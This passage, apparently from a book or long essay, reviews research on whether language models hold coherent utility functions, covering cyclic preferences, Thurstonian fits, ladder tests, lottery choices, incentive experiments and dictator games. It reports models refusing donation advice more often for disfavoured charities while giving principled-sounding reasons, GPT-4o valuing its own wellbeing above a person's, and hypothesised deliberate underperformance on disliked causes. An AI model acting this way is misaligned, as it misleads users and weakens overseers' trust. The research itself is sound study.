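A beats B in the first and third rankings, so the model answers "A" with probability 0.6. It also answers "B" over C, and "C" over A, with probability 0.6 each. If it always gives its most likely answer, it has the same cyclic preferences as the agent that lost $3. The cause is the same as with Ann, Bob and Cath, whose majority preferences formed a cycle even though each person's were consistent.

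Probability judgements can go wrong in the same way. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the view that A is 30% likely and B 40%, 0.3 to the view that A is 10% likely and B 20%, and 0.3 to the view that A is 20% likely and B 10%. Its most likely answers are then 30% for A and 40% for B. But "A or B" is 30% likely under both of the last two views, which have a combined weight of 0.6, so its most likely answer for "A or B" is 30%. A bookmaker can sell it a $100 bet on A for $30 and one on B for $40, and buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel, and the model loses $40 whatever happens. A sensible person with the same doubts would average the three views and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up correctly.

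Goldstein's title claims more than these examples establish. If a model gives more than half its probability to a single ranking and always picks the most likely answer, its choices can't form a cycle. If it draws answers at random, any uncertainty can produce a cycle, though perhaps rarely. Goldstein also assumes that the probabilities of a model's answers reflect a single underlying view of the question, and that the model stays uncertain. He defends the second assumption by arguing that training penalises extreme predictions and that varied answers best predict varied human text.

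Goldstein thinks a further stage of training, in which developers reward the answers that people prefer, is irrelevant to his argument. This seems to be a mistake, because after that stage the model's probabilities are no longer just forecasts of text. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before the further training and much less closely afterwards. Goldstein's defence of uncertainty depends on forecasting. He says that a person trapped inside a language model, able to control only the probabilities of its words, couldn't avoid the losing bets, but she could avoid them by putting nearly all the probability on "21%".

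A suitable reward would push the model in that direction. Suppose developers score forecasts with a standard penalty, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not). Given the doubts described above, the model gets the lowest average penalty by answering 21%, 25% and 46%. The incentive is small, however, since answering 30% instead of 21% adds only 0.09², or 0.0081, to the average penalty. Mehul Damani and colleagues used a reward of this type in 2025 and found that it made models' stated confidence more accurate, while rewarding them only for correct answers had made it less accurate.

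We can do the same with the cycle. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the best policy under this arrangement, the odds of answering A over B are

new odds = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

where r is the reward for each answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Let the rewards be 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, whatever the alternative, and let β be 1.

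| Choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 80% |
| B over C | 60% | 80% |
| A over C | 40% | 83% |

The most likely answers now follow a consistent ranking, although the model isn't certain of any of them. If it samples its answers from its probabilities, the chance that three of them form a cycle falls from 28% to 14%. So the architecture doesn't prevent consistent choices, contrary to what Goldstein says. But the calculation assumed that A earns the same reward against B as against C. If the rewards come from people like Ann, Bob and Cath, voting on each pair separately, then A earns more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Training would then make the cycle more reliable.

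The earlier training does leave traces. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that to understand language models we have to consider the problem they were trained to solve, predicting text from the internet. They found that GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was unlikely, although the decoding method is the same. They later tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that had learned by reinforcement to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, but still did better on likely answers than on unlikely ones. These tests measure skill, not preference, so they support Goldstein only indirectly.

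Goldstein thinks models that can consult their previous answers could avoid this problem. If A and B can't both be true, a model that has already assigned 30% to A and 40% to B in the same conversation can calculate that it should assign 70% to "A or B". As in his work with Levinstein, each conversation may then involve a separate agent, whose preferences depend on how the model happened to answer the first few questions.

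He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from a rogue AI, which would keep accepting the trades even if it knew about the trick. That might work on a system that received each offer in a fresh conversation with no record of the others. A system that manages money over weeks needs to keep accounts, which would show it paying three times for something it already had.

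## Do language models' choices fit a single utility function?

Goldstein made up the probabilities that produced his cycle, so his example doesn't show how often real models make cyclic choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models from 2023 and 2024. They drew up a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", allowing only a letter as the answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, then ten more times with the outcomes swapped.

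Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers first asked about a random selection of pairs and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. In each later round, they added pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had come up least often, then re-estimated the utilities. This avoids wasting questions on pairs where the model's preference is already fairly clear.

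### A bell curve for every outcome

A model may choose the kayak seven times out of ten, which a single fixed number for each outcome can't explain. Mazeika's group therefore used a method that the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927. In a Thurstonian model, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It is as though the chooser draws a value for each of the two outcomes and takes the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

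P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 1 and the job at McDonald's a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, so the fraction is about 1.41. Φ(1.41) is about 0.92, so the model should choose the kayak 92% of the time. If a third outcome has a mean of −1 and the same standard deviation, the model should choose the job over it 92% of the time and the kayak over it 99.8% of the time. The researchers find the means and standard deviations that best match the recorded answers, then check them against pairs they had left out.

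The distances between these utilities come from how consistently the model chooses one option over another, while the 0.6 for the book came from gambles. The two methods need not agree. For example, someone might always take $101 over $100 without caring much about the extra dollar.

Mazeika and colleagues checked this by including lotteries among the options and comparing each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their odds. They also tested events with no stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 should be roughly the average for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In both tests, the fitted utility was closer to the weighted average in more capable models. This is some of their best evidence, because the Thurstonian formula doesn't guarantee it.

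The researchers measured capability mainly by scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores expressed firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. Cycles were also rarer, appearing in less than 1% of triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the labels, or placed the questions among software logs.

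The researchers then used the fitted utilities to calculate exchange rates. According to these, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They got such figures by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives or N years of healthy life:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose, using invented values, that two countries both have a = 0.5, but b is 1.15 higher for the first. To make up the difference, ln N has to be 2.3 higher for the second country, which means ten times as many lives. With a = 0.25, it would take a hundred times as many. So a model that hardly distinguishes between ten deaths and a hundred can seem to make appalling trades, even if it only modestly prefers one country to the other. The exchange rates may summarise the answers correctly, but they combine a bias towards some people with an insensitivity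 to numbers.

### What counts as noise

A network that has to answer "A" or "B" calculates the same probabilities each time it is asked the same question. Its answers vary because they are sampled from those probabilities, so no utility inside the network has to fluctuate. As with the diner and her noodles, the formula fits equally well whether we assume a stable preference behind the noise or only a tendency to give one answer or the other.

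The formula also assumes that an outcome has the same bell curve whatever it is compared with, and that the two draws are independent. The second assumption is plainly wrong for similar outcomes. Suppose a horse has a mean utility of 1, a horse with a saddle has a mean of 1.05, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula predicts that the chooser takes the saddle 53% of the time. But somebody who is unsure how much she wants a horse is unsure about both options in the same way, and she will take the free saddle every time. Thurstone's more general version allows for this by letting the draws be correlated.

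Some answers depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. That improvement is weak evidence for indifference. Utilities assigned to outcomes can't represent a habit of answering "A", so averaging out the habit should improve the predictions whatever caused it.

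Changing the amount of money gives them better evidence. GPT-4o consistently chose the money when it was $10,000, and the car when the money was only $1,000. So its choice does depend on what is offered, and $3,000 falls between the amounts where its preference is clear. But this doesn't distinguish indifference from the kind of gap in Thornley's example of Rome and Oslo. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money at $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders, it would have a gap in its preferences, and averaging the two orders would hide that gap by recording a tie.

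The researchers also trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and the predictions improved with model size. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities. As with Othello-GPT, finding out whether the models use that information would require altering the activity.

### Seven steps up a ladder

If you prefer a holiday to a book, you should still prefer it after somebody upgrades the hotel. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of statements from the *Utility Engineering* list, changing one relevant feature to form a ladder from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a slump lasting years to a mild dip lasting months. After human checks and an audit by another model, GPT-5.5, they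 kept 100 ladders.

They then compared each of the seven steps with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, using 20 trials per pair, ten in each order. Each ladder and comparison statement together give a curve of seven win rates, so each model produces 3,000 curves. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the percentage of curves that never fall from one step to the next. The researchers tested 16 model configurations, including some models both with and without time to reason before answering. The last two columns below show how often a statistical test found that the win rates tended to rise.

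| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Tends to rise, reasoning off | Tends to rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The test is severe because a single dip anywhere fails the whole curve. If each of the six moves up a ladder independently had a 90% chance of avoiding a dip, only 53% of curves would pass. Sampling noise could also cause many failures. If a model's true chances of choosing the seven steps were 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, 20 independent trials at each step would still produce at least one dip more than half the time. The researchers avoided most of this noise by setting the temperature to 0, at which a model should give its most likely answer every time. The dips are therefore more likely to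 reflect the wording of the statements or the order of the options.

In another respect the test is lenient, because a completely flat curve passes. If the comparison statement described an asteroid strike, a model would always choose each of the seven steps over it, and we would not learn whether it could rank them. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score, 80.1%, but also the lowest share of curves with a rising trend, 58%, and Ajayi and colleagues describe its average curves as notably flat. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the main score but lowered the share of curves with a rising trend. Some of the improvement may therefore come from curves that became flat.

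The paper's milder measures are much more favourable. Across all the configurations, 59.5% of curves never fall, but 77.2% show a significant tendency to rise. On average, the closest curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in the original, though this measure also gives credit to curves that run the wrong way. The researchers also fitted a formula to 80% of the step-and-statement pairs and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder statement and another in which it chose the comparison, the formula gave the first a higher probability about 92% of the time. With the steps shuffled, this fell to 66%. So the models clearly respond to the feature that varies along the ladder, but they don't reliably keep all seven steps in order.

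The ladders themselves could be at fault. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step changed only the intended feature, and just 9 of the original 146 ladders passed at every step. The researchers dropped the 22 clear failures but kept the inconclusive ones, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive. However, when the tested models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the higher one 97% of the time on average.

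Because of this agreement, many of the dips become preference cycles. Suppose a model prefers step 5 to step 4 when it sees them together, prefers step 4 to a statement about a kayak, and prefers the kayak statement to step 5. No utility function fits all three choices, whatever order the designers intended for the ladder.

Such cycles are compatible with the rate of under 1% in *Utility Engineering*, because cycles depend heavily on how close the outcomes are. Take three outcomes whose mean utilities are 1 apart, with standard deviations of 0.5, and let the chooser draw new values for every comparison. About 0.8% of triples will form a cycle. If the means are only 0.1 apart, the figure is 24%, which is nearly as bad as choosing at random. A random triple from a list containing kayaks, asteroids and interest rates will usually be well spread out, whereas neighbouring steps of a ladder are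 close by design. (The trend with capability still means something, since weaker models produced more cycles on the same list.)

Independent noise can't be the whole explanation. If two steps are close enough for noise to reverse their order when each is compared with a kayak, models should also have trouble telling them apart when they see them together, and they didn't. It seems more likely that models compare two versions of the same sentence by noticing which is stronger, but compare a recession with a kayak in some other way. Their choices in one kind of comparison then don't have to be consistent with their choices in the other.

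Ajayi and colleagues also question whether coherence grows with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 with reasoning on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output, might make the small model more coherent, but they haven't tested this. Given the problem with flat curves, we shouldn't read much into small differences between models. Reasoning doesn't help every model either. It slightly raised the scores of Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

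They found that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom, and most consistent about life and species. They attribute this to disagreement about religion and freedom in the text that models learn from, which the models reproduce. But the religion category contains only one ladder, personal freedom three, and life and species four, so the results may reflect a few sentences more than the topics.

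### Choosing between lotteries

A list of 500 separate utilities doesn't predict anything about a 501st outcome. A formula that gives the utility of any amount of money does, and Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, looked for formulas of this kind. They asked six small open models to choose between pairs of lotteries, such as these:

- a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $200;
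- a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140.

They then tried many families of utility function that economists use for attitudes to risk, and combined each with the same kind of noise as in inverse reinforcement learning. For two lotteries, the rule is

P(first lottery) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(EU₁ − EU₂)))

where EU₁ and EU₂ are the lotteries' expected utilities, and β measures how strongly the model responds to the difference. Suppose the utility of an amount of money is its square root, which is the function of a moderately cautious person. The first lottery is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 14.14 = 12.07 and the second 0.6 × 10.95 + 0.4 × 11.83 = 11.31. With β = 1, the chooser takes the first lottery 68% of the time, and with β = 5, 98% of the time. Once the researchers have estimated β and the shape of the curve, they can predict a choice between any two lotteries.

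Three of the models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were trained differently. The best formula predicted 69.6% of new choices for the version trained only to predict text, 93.9% for the version trained to follow instructions, and 60.1% for the version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Instruction training also raised accuracy for a second base model, Qwen2.5 7B, from 74.9% to 82.7%.

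All three Llama versions have about eight billion parameters, so size can't explain the differences between them. The main experiments in *Utility Engineering* used chat models, so the coherence that seems to emerge with scale may depend partly on what developers do after the first stage of training.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models with a poor fit follow more complicated rules. These models may instead be less decisive. If a model has a 68% chance of choosing one lottery, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 68% of the time on average, even with the right utility function. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could ask each question many times and check whether the formula predicts how often the model chooses each lottery.

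They also gave the models a 13-question survey that financial advisers use to measure risk tolerance. All six models scored as average, although different families of functions best fitted their lottery choices, so models with similar survey scores can evidently have quite different patterns of choice.

### What would the traveller pay?

Some software asks a language model to estimate what its user wants, then searches for the flight or apartment with the highest estimated utility. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. They gave six models a short description of a user, for example someone who mainly wants a short trip but still cares about the price. The models estimated this user's preferences and never said what they would choose for themselves.

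The researchers asked two kinds of question, each in a fresh conversation: the most the user would pay for a flight, and how much the price of a second flight would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and at most $480 for flight B, which costs $350. Flight A would then leave her $100 better off and flight B $130 better off, so B could cost $30 more before she stopped preferring it. If the model answers the second kind of question by saying that B has to become $10 cheaper, she should choose B according to its first two answers but A according to its third.

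For each user and type of purchase, the researchers looked for the values that best fitted all the answers, with no limits on the value of any item. Each model had nine such sets of answers. In five models, all nine sets departed from the best fit by more than chance could explain, and in Qwen 3.6 27B four sets did. The typical error was 2–5% of the price for flights, 2–6% for apartments and 19–45% for hotels. The hotel and flight errors aren't quite comparable, because the flight fit had 19 adjustable values for 38 answers, while the hotel fit had only three for 23 and so had much less room to absorb inconsistencies.

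Qwen had the largest error on hotels but the fewest statistically clear failures. Its answers may have varied more between attempts, which would make large discrepancies harder to distinguish from chance.

When a model compared two options directly, its answer often didn't match the difference between its separate valuations of them. The mismatch was statistically clear in 42–88% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. In one to six comparisons per model, the two methods gave opposite recommendations, with both results clearly different from zero. Ford and colleagues also split changes, such as a longer flight, into smaller steps and added up the answers. With GPT-OSS 120B, the gap between the total and the direct answer grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, although they tried only four such changes.

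Their test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user throughout, so it doesn't allow for a tight budget. They also had no human answers, and what people say they would pay is known to depend on how they are asked. Even so, a designer who gets values from one kind of question and price differences from the other shouldn't treat the two as measurements on the same scale.

The results provide little evidence about whether the models have coherent preferences of their own. A model with coherent preferences could still give inconsistent estimates of what a customer would pay, and a model could estimate a customer's preferences perfectly without having any itself.

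### Have values emerged?

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", while Ajayi and colleagues think that the models' behaviour is better described as a regularity inherited from text. The experiments don't conflict much, because they tested different kinds of prediction. In the pairs that Mazeika's group held back, the model had already compared each outcome with others, so those comparisons could be used to predict most of the remaining choices. The ladder experiment changed the outcomes themselves, and the earlier comparisons can't predict how the model will rank a changed outcome.

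The high accuracy supports the modest claim that models' answers to this kind of question aren't arbitrary and have become more orderly as models have become more capable. That is a useful finding, because many people had assumed that a model's stated preferences were a jumble. But the claim that a model has values usually includes more than this. If someone values saving lives, we expect her to care more when more lives are at stake, and we expect her answers to depend little on whether we ask her to choose, name a price or compare two rescue plans. The ladder results count only partly against this stronger claim, since most curves do rise.

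Ajayi and colleagues require nearly every curve to be free of dips before taking talk of emergent values seriously, which is too strict. They didn't give the ladders to any people, and human choices between close alternatives aren't perfectly orderly either. If people scored 60%, we wouldn't conclude that they had no values. By Dennett's standard, a ranking with exceptions can still be a real pattern. But because of the exceptions, we can't treat the fitted numbers as exact and calculate freely with them, as the exchange rates for human lives require.

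A good fit also does not show whose values the utilities represent. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. They also had a model answer as various American politicians by adding one sentence to the prompt. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

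A model might have learned only which outcomes people generally call better. Such a model would still rank global poverty and asteroids sensibly, give similar answers in French and Korean, and improve as it learned more about people. To tell whether a model prefers those outcomes itself, researchers have to give it some way to bring them about.

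## Does a fitted utility predict what a model does in other settings?

A model that prefers saving elephants to saving cockroaches might write a better essay for a competition if winning would save elephants. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) ran this kind of competition with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

The experimenters first asked the models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted Thurstonian utilities to the answers as Mazeika's group had done. They produced four rankings for each model. Three covered saving the lives of followers of different religions, animals of different species and people from different countries, and the fourth covered political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every ranking. Within a group, the models almost always preferred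 saving more lives to saving fewer. Most of the preferences were unsurprising, though two models ranked saving one artificial intelligence about as low as saving one cockroach. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, also mentions some disturbing preferences, such as valuing people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. The two prompts in a pair differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one and from the bottom third in the other. There were 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and type of outcome. Three other models judged the writing by comparing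 the two pieces in each pair, in both orders, without seeing the prizes.

Excluding ties, the judges chose the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First piece wins | 95% interval |
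|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

In the effort test, the sponsor would fund care at a children's hospital whether or not the prompt contained the plea. The plea made essays about 17 words longer and reports on failures about 66 words longer, and the reports proposed more concrete remedies. A high-ranked prize added 0.3 words to an essay and 1.6 to a report. In the test of harmful outcomes, the researchers excluded outright refusals, so the lower win rate reflects worse writing by models that complied.

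The judges picked the high-ranked side in roughly 24% of the 8,400 pairs and the low-ranked side in 22%, and declared a tie in the other 54%. These figures are consistent with an effect of two or three points, but they rule out one as large as the effect of calling the model "world-class".

### Why might a valued prize make no difference?

Expected utility theory doesn't in general predict that an agent will try harder for a bigger prize. If effort has no downside, the agent should do its best whenever winning is better than losing, whether the prize is a thousand lives or one. So a model that cares about lives could have done its best for both prizes and written equally well. But it should then also have done its best for the children's hospital, and adding a plea to that prompt improved the writing a great deal. High-ranked prizes did no better than the hospital prompt without the plea,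 winning 48.6% of those comparisons.

This explanation also fits poorly with the policy results. Models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion near the bottom, and presumably would prefer that nobody funded it. A model that acted on that preference should write badly on purpose, even if writing well took no extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable link between the size of the utility gap and writing quality for policies or any other type of outcome.

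A more promising explanation is that the plea changed how the models interpreted the request. An ordinary request for an essay seems to call for an ordinary essay, so a model trained to follow instructions may write just that. This would explain why the plea worked, but a model that wanted the prize would have had its own reason to do more than the user seemed to expect.

The models may also not have believed the offer, since it is implausible that a sponsor would save 60 orcas in return for a good translation. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the prize is worth 100 units of utility to the model, and the effort lowers its utility by 1. If the model is certain that the sponsor will keep the promise, the expected gain from the effort is 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance of that, the expected gain is 0.1 × 100 × 0.01 − 1 = −0.9,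 so the effort isn't worthwhile.

None of the control conditions rules out disbelief. A plea for effort can work on a model that thinks the sponsor is fictional. Models do respond to the sentence about the sponsor when the outcome is harmful, but developers train models to avoid contributing to harm, and a description of harm may trigger that avoidance whether or not the model expects anyone to get hurt. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference, though reasoning wouldn't make them believe an implausible offer. If disbelief is the right explanation, the models could still have the preferences that the rankings suggest. But the rankings would be of little use for predicting behaviour wherever a model treats the stakes as made up, which may include many tests.

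Writing quality may also be the wrong thing to measure. People who care about elephants are more likely to show it in what they donate to than in how well they translate a page of Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman found similar results on several other tasks. Models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% with no incentive. But all of these tests measure how well a model does an assigned task, and none lets it choose between tasks.

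Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual methods of measuring preferences don't find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. That seems right for these models and tasks, with the reservation about disbelief. They didn't test the most capable models of the time, because of the cost.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already found behaviour that a model's preferences do predict. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five unnamed leading models to compare every possible pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and used the answers to rank the recipients for each model. They also had each model rank 36 of them directly. The two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.91 in every model, where 1 would mean an identical order.

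In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. Rankings based on the models' answers correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the models again favoured the recipients they preferred. Nobody told them to follow their preferences, but when asking about two recipients, the user acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to do so.

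The models often refused to give this advice, and they refused more often for recipients they preferred less. Their stated reasons also changed. Three of the models called donating a personal decision in 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred recipients, compared with at least 96% for the most-preferred. A user given a principled reason for a refusal wouldn't know that the model might have answered about another charity.

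The results for performance were much weaker. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred. On harder tasks that required tools, such as finding information on the web or breaking into a practice computer system, preferences made no detectable difference. But the researchers used only ten recipients for these tasks and ran each combination five times, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

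Slama and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training models to be helpful may override their preferences whenever a user needs a task done well. If so, preferences could start to matter when the helpful thing to do is unclear. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too shallow to change how hard a model works. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because it only measured correlations. If researchers could make a model like a charity more and its advice then changed, that would be better evidence that the preference produces the advice.

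The success with donation advice is also less impressive than the correlations make it look. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question when the options are charities. A model that had only learned which charities people speak well of would answer both the same way. The finding still matters to anyone who asks for such advice, because the advice has the same effect on where the money goes whether or not it reflects a desire.

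### Half of the pot

Economists use the dictator game to test whether people care how much money others get. One player divides a sum, and the other cannot punish a low offer. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave a version of the game to ten open models released by late 2025, most small enough to run on one graphics processor. The model offers a proportion p of the pot to the other player. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing.

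Most of the models offered something close to half, whatever the size of the pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little. To estimate how much each model disliked unequal outcomes, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on work by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0)

The first term is the share the player keeps. The weight α penalises keeping more than half, and β penalises keeping less than half. If α is 1.5, offering nothing is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and offering half is worth 0.5, so the player should offer half. If α is 0.2, offering nothing is worth 0.8, so the player should keep everything. The best choice changes at α = 0.5. No value of α makes an offer of 40% the single best choice, so the formula can only account for such offers as noise around offering nothing or offering half. The models had values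 of α from about 1.5 to 3.7, except for Maverick and Gemma 3. Gemma 3's answers never varied enough to fit. The average that Cook and colleagues cite for people is about 0.4.

These figures are for one way of framing the prompt, and Mistral Small 3.1's offers varied with the framing even though the payoffs were the same. It recommended an offer of about 1% when advising "Player A" and offered about 16% when the prompt addressed it as a player. It offered about 44% when the prompt described the game from outside and then asked it to take the role of Player A.

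Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as currency trading. A trader can offer a position worth $100,000 at a discount p, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as in the dictator game, but most offers moved towards zero, so a value of α from the dictator game won't predict what the model does as a trader. One could say that the models' preference for fairness applies between people and not to discounts for institutional buyers, which is reasonable, but then the utility depends on more than who gets how much.

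The training data of many of the models evidently included accounts of these experiments. Phi 4, for instance, justified an offer of 40% by citing what players commonly accept. That matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. The estimate of α for such a model may partly measure its recall of findings about human subjects. The disguise seems to have worked partly by making the models less likely to draw on that literature.

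The researchers also changed the networks' internal activity directly. They gave a model pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described it as "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other as "a fair and equitable agent". The difference in internal activity between the two gives a direction called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model played the dictator game moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. Subtracting a large enough multiple made even Gemma 3 begin to share. The researchers had built the vector entirely from the trading version, so its effect carried over to a different setting.

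Adding the vector changes the model's choice, whereas the probes that Mazeika's group trained only predict utilities. The result shows that something in the network that separates fair from selfish behaviour can control the offers, but not that the model's ordinary offers come from it. The vector represents the difference between two instructions, so adding it may have much the same effect as giving the model one of them.

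Cook and colleagues then tried to measure patience. In their task, an unemployed worker receives a daily benefit and a daily job offer. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage for life, or refuse it, collect the benefit and wait for another offer. A patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts should show how much it values the future. But nearly all the models accepted some wages below the benefit. No degree of patience can justify this, since refusing every offer would pay more. The versions of Phi 4 trained to reason made this mistake more often than the ordinary version. The fitted preferences were also less stable than in the dictator game.

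### The missing probability

The job-search prompt stated the odds, but in most decisions a model has to form its own view of them. A doctor's threshold for treatment shows how much depends on this. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, M the cost of missing a case and F the cost of a false alarm. The doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating when the two expected costs are equal:

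pM = (1 − p)F, so M/F = (1 − p)/p

Suppose a model starts recommending treatment when the probability of illness reaches 0.2. If it estimates that probability correctly, it weighs a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm (M/F = 0.8/0.2 = 4). If it instead acts as though the probability for the same patients were 0.5, it weighs the two mistakes equally (M/F = 0.5/0.5 = 1). Its recommendations are the same in both cases, but a hospital that thinks it treats too many people should change how the model weighs mistakes in the first case and correct the model's estimates in the second.

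One can ask the model for its probability, but the number it states may have nothing to do with how it decides. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests of whether stated probabilities are related to decisions. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a diagnosis, and asked for a decision about the same patient in a separate conversation. They also knew which patients were ill.

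The first test is whether the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose the model treats half of the patients to whom it gives a 20% chance of illness. If 30% of those it treats are ill but only 10% of the others are, the 20% figure is right on average, but the decisions partly separate the ill from the healthy. An agent that acted on the 20% figure would regard all these patients as equally likely to be ill, so its decisions could separate them only by luck.

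A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would pass this test, so a second test requires the decisions to shift towards options that are more worthwhile for an ill patient as the stated probability rises. The researchers don't need to know the model's utilities for either test. They only need to assume that utility depends solely on the decision and whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on every detail of the patient's description, some utility function would fit any set of decisions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's function does.

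On four kinds of diagnosis, the models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Some of it could be harmless. For example, a model that rounds its stated probabilities to the nearest 10% but decides by the unrounded figures will fail the first test, though most people would still say it had reported its belief.

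Researchers can use stated probabilities to estimate the costs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. A model could say the patient was ill, say the patient was not ill, or defer the decision.

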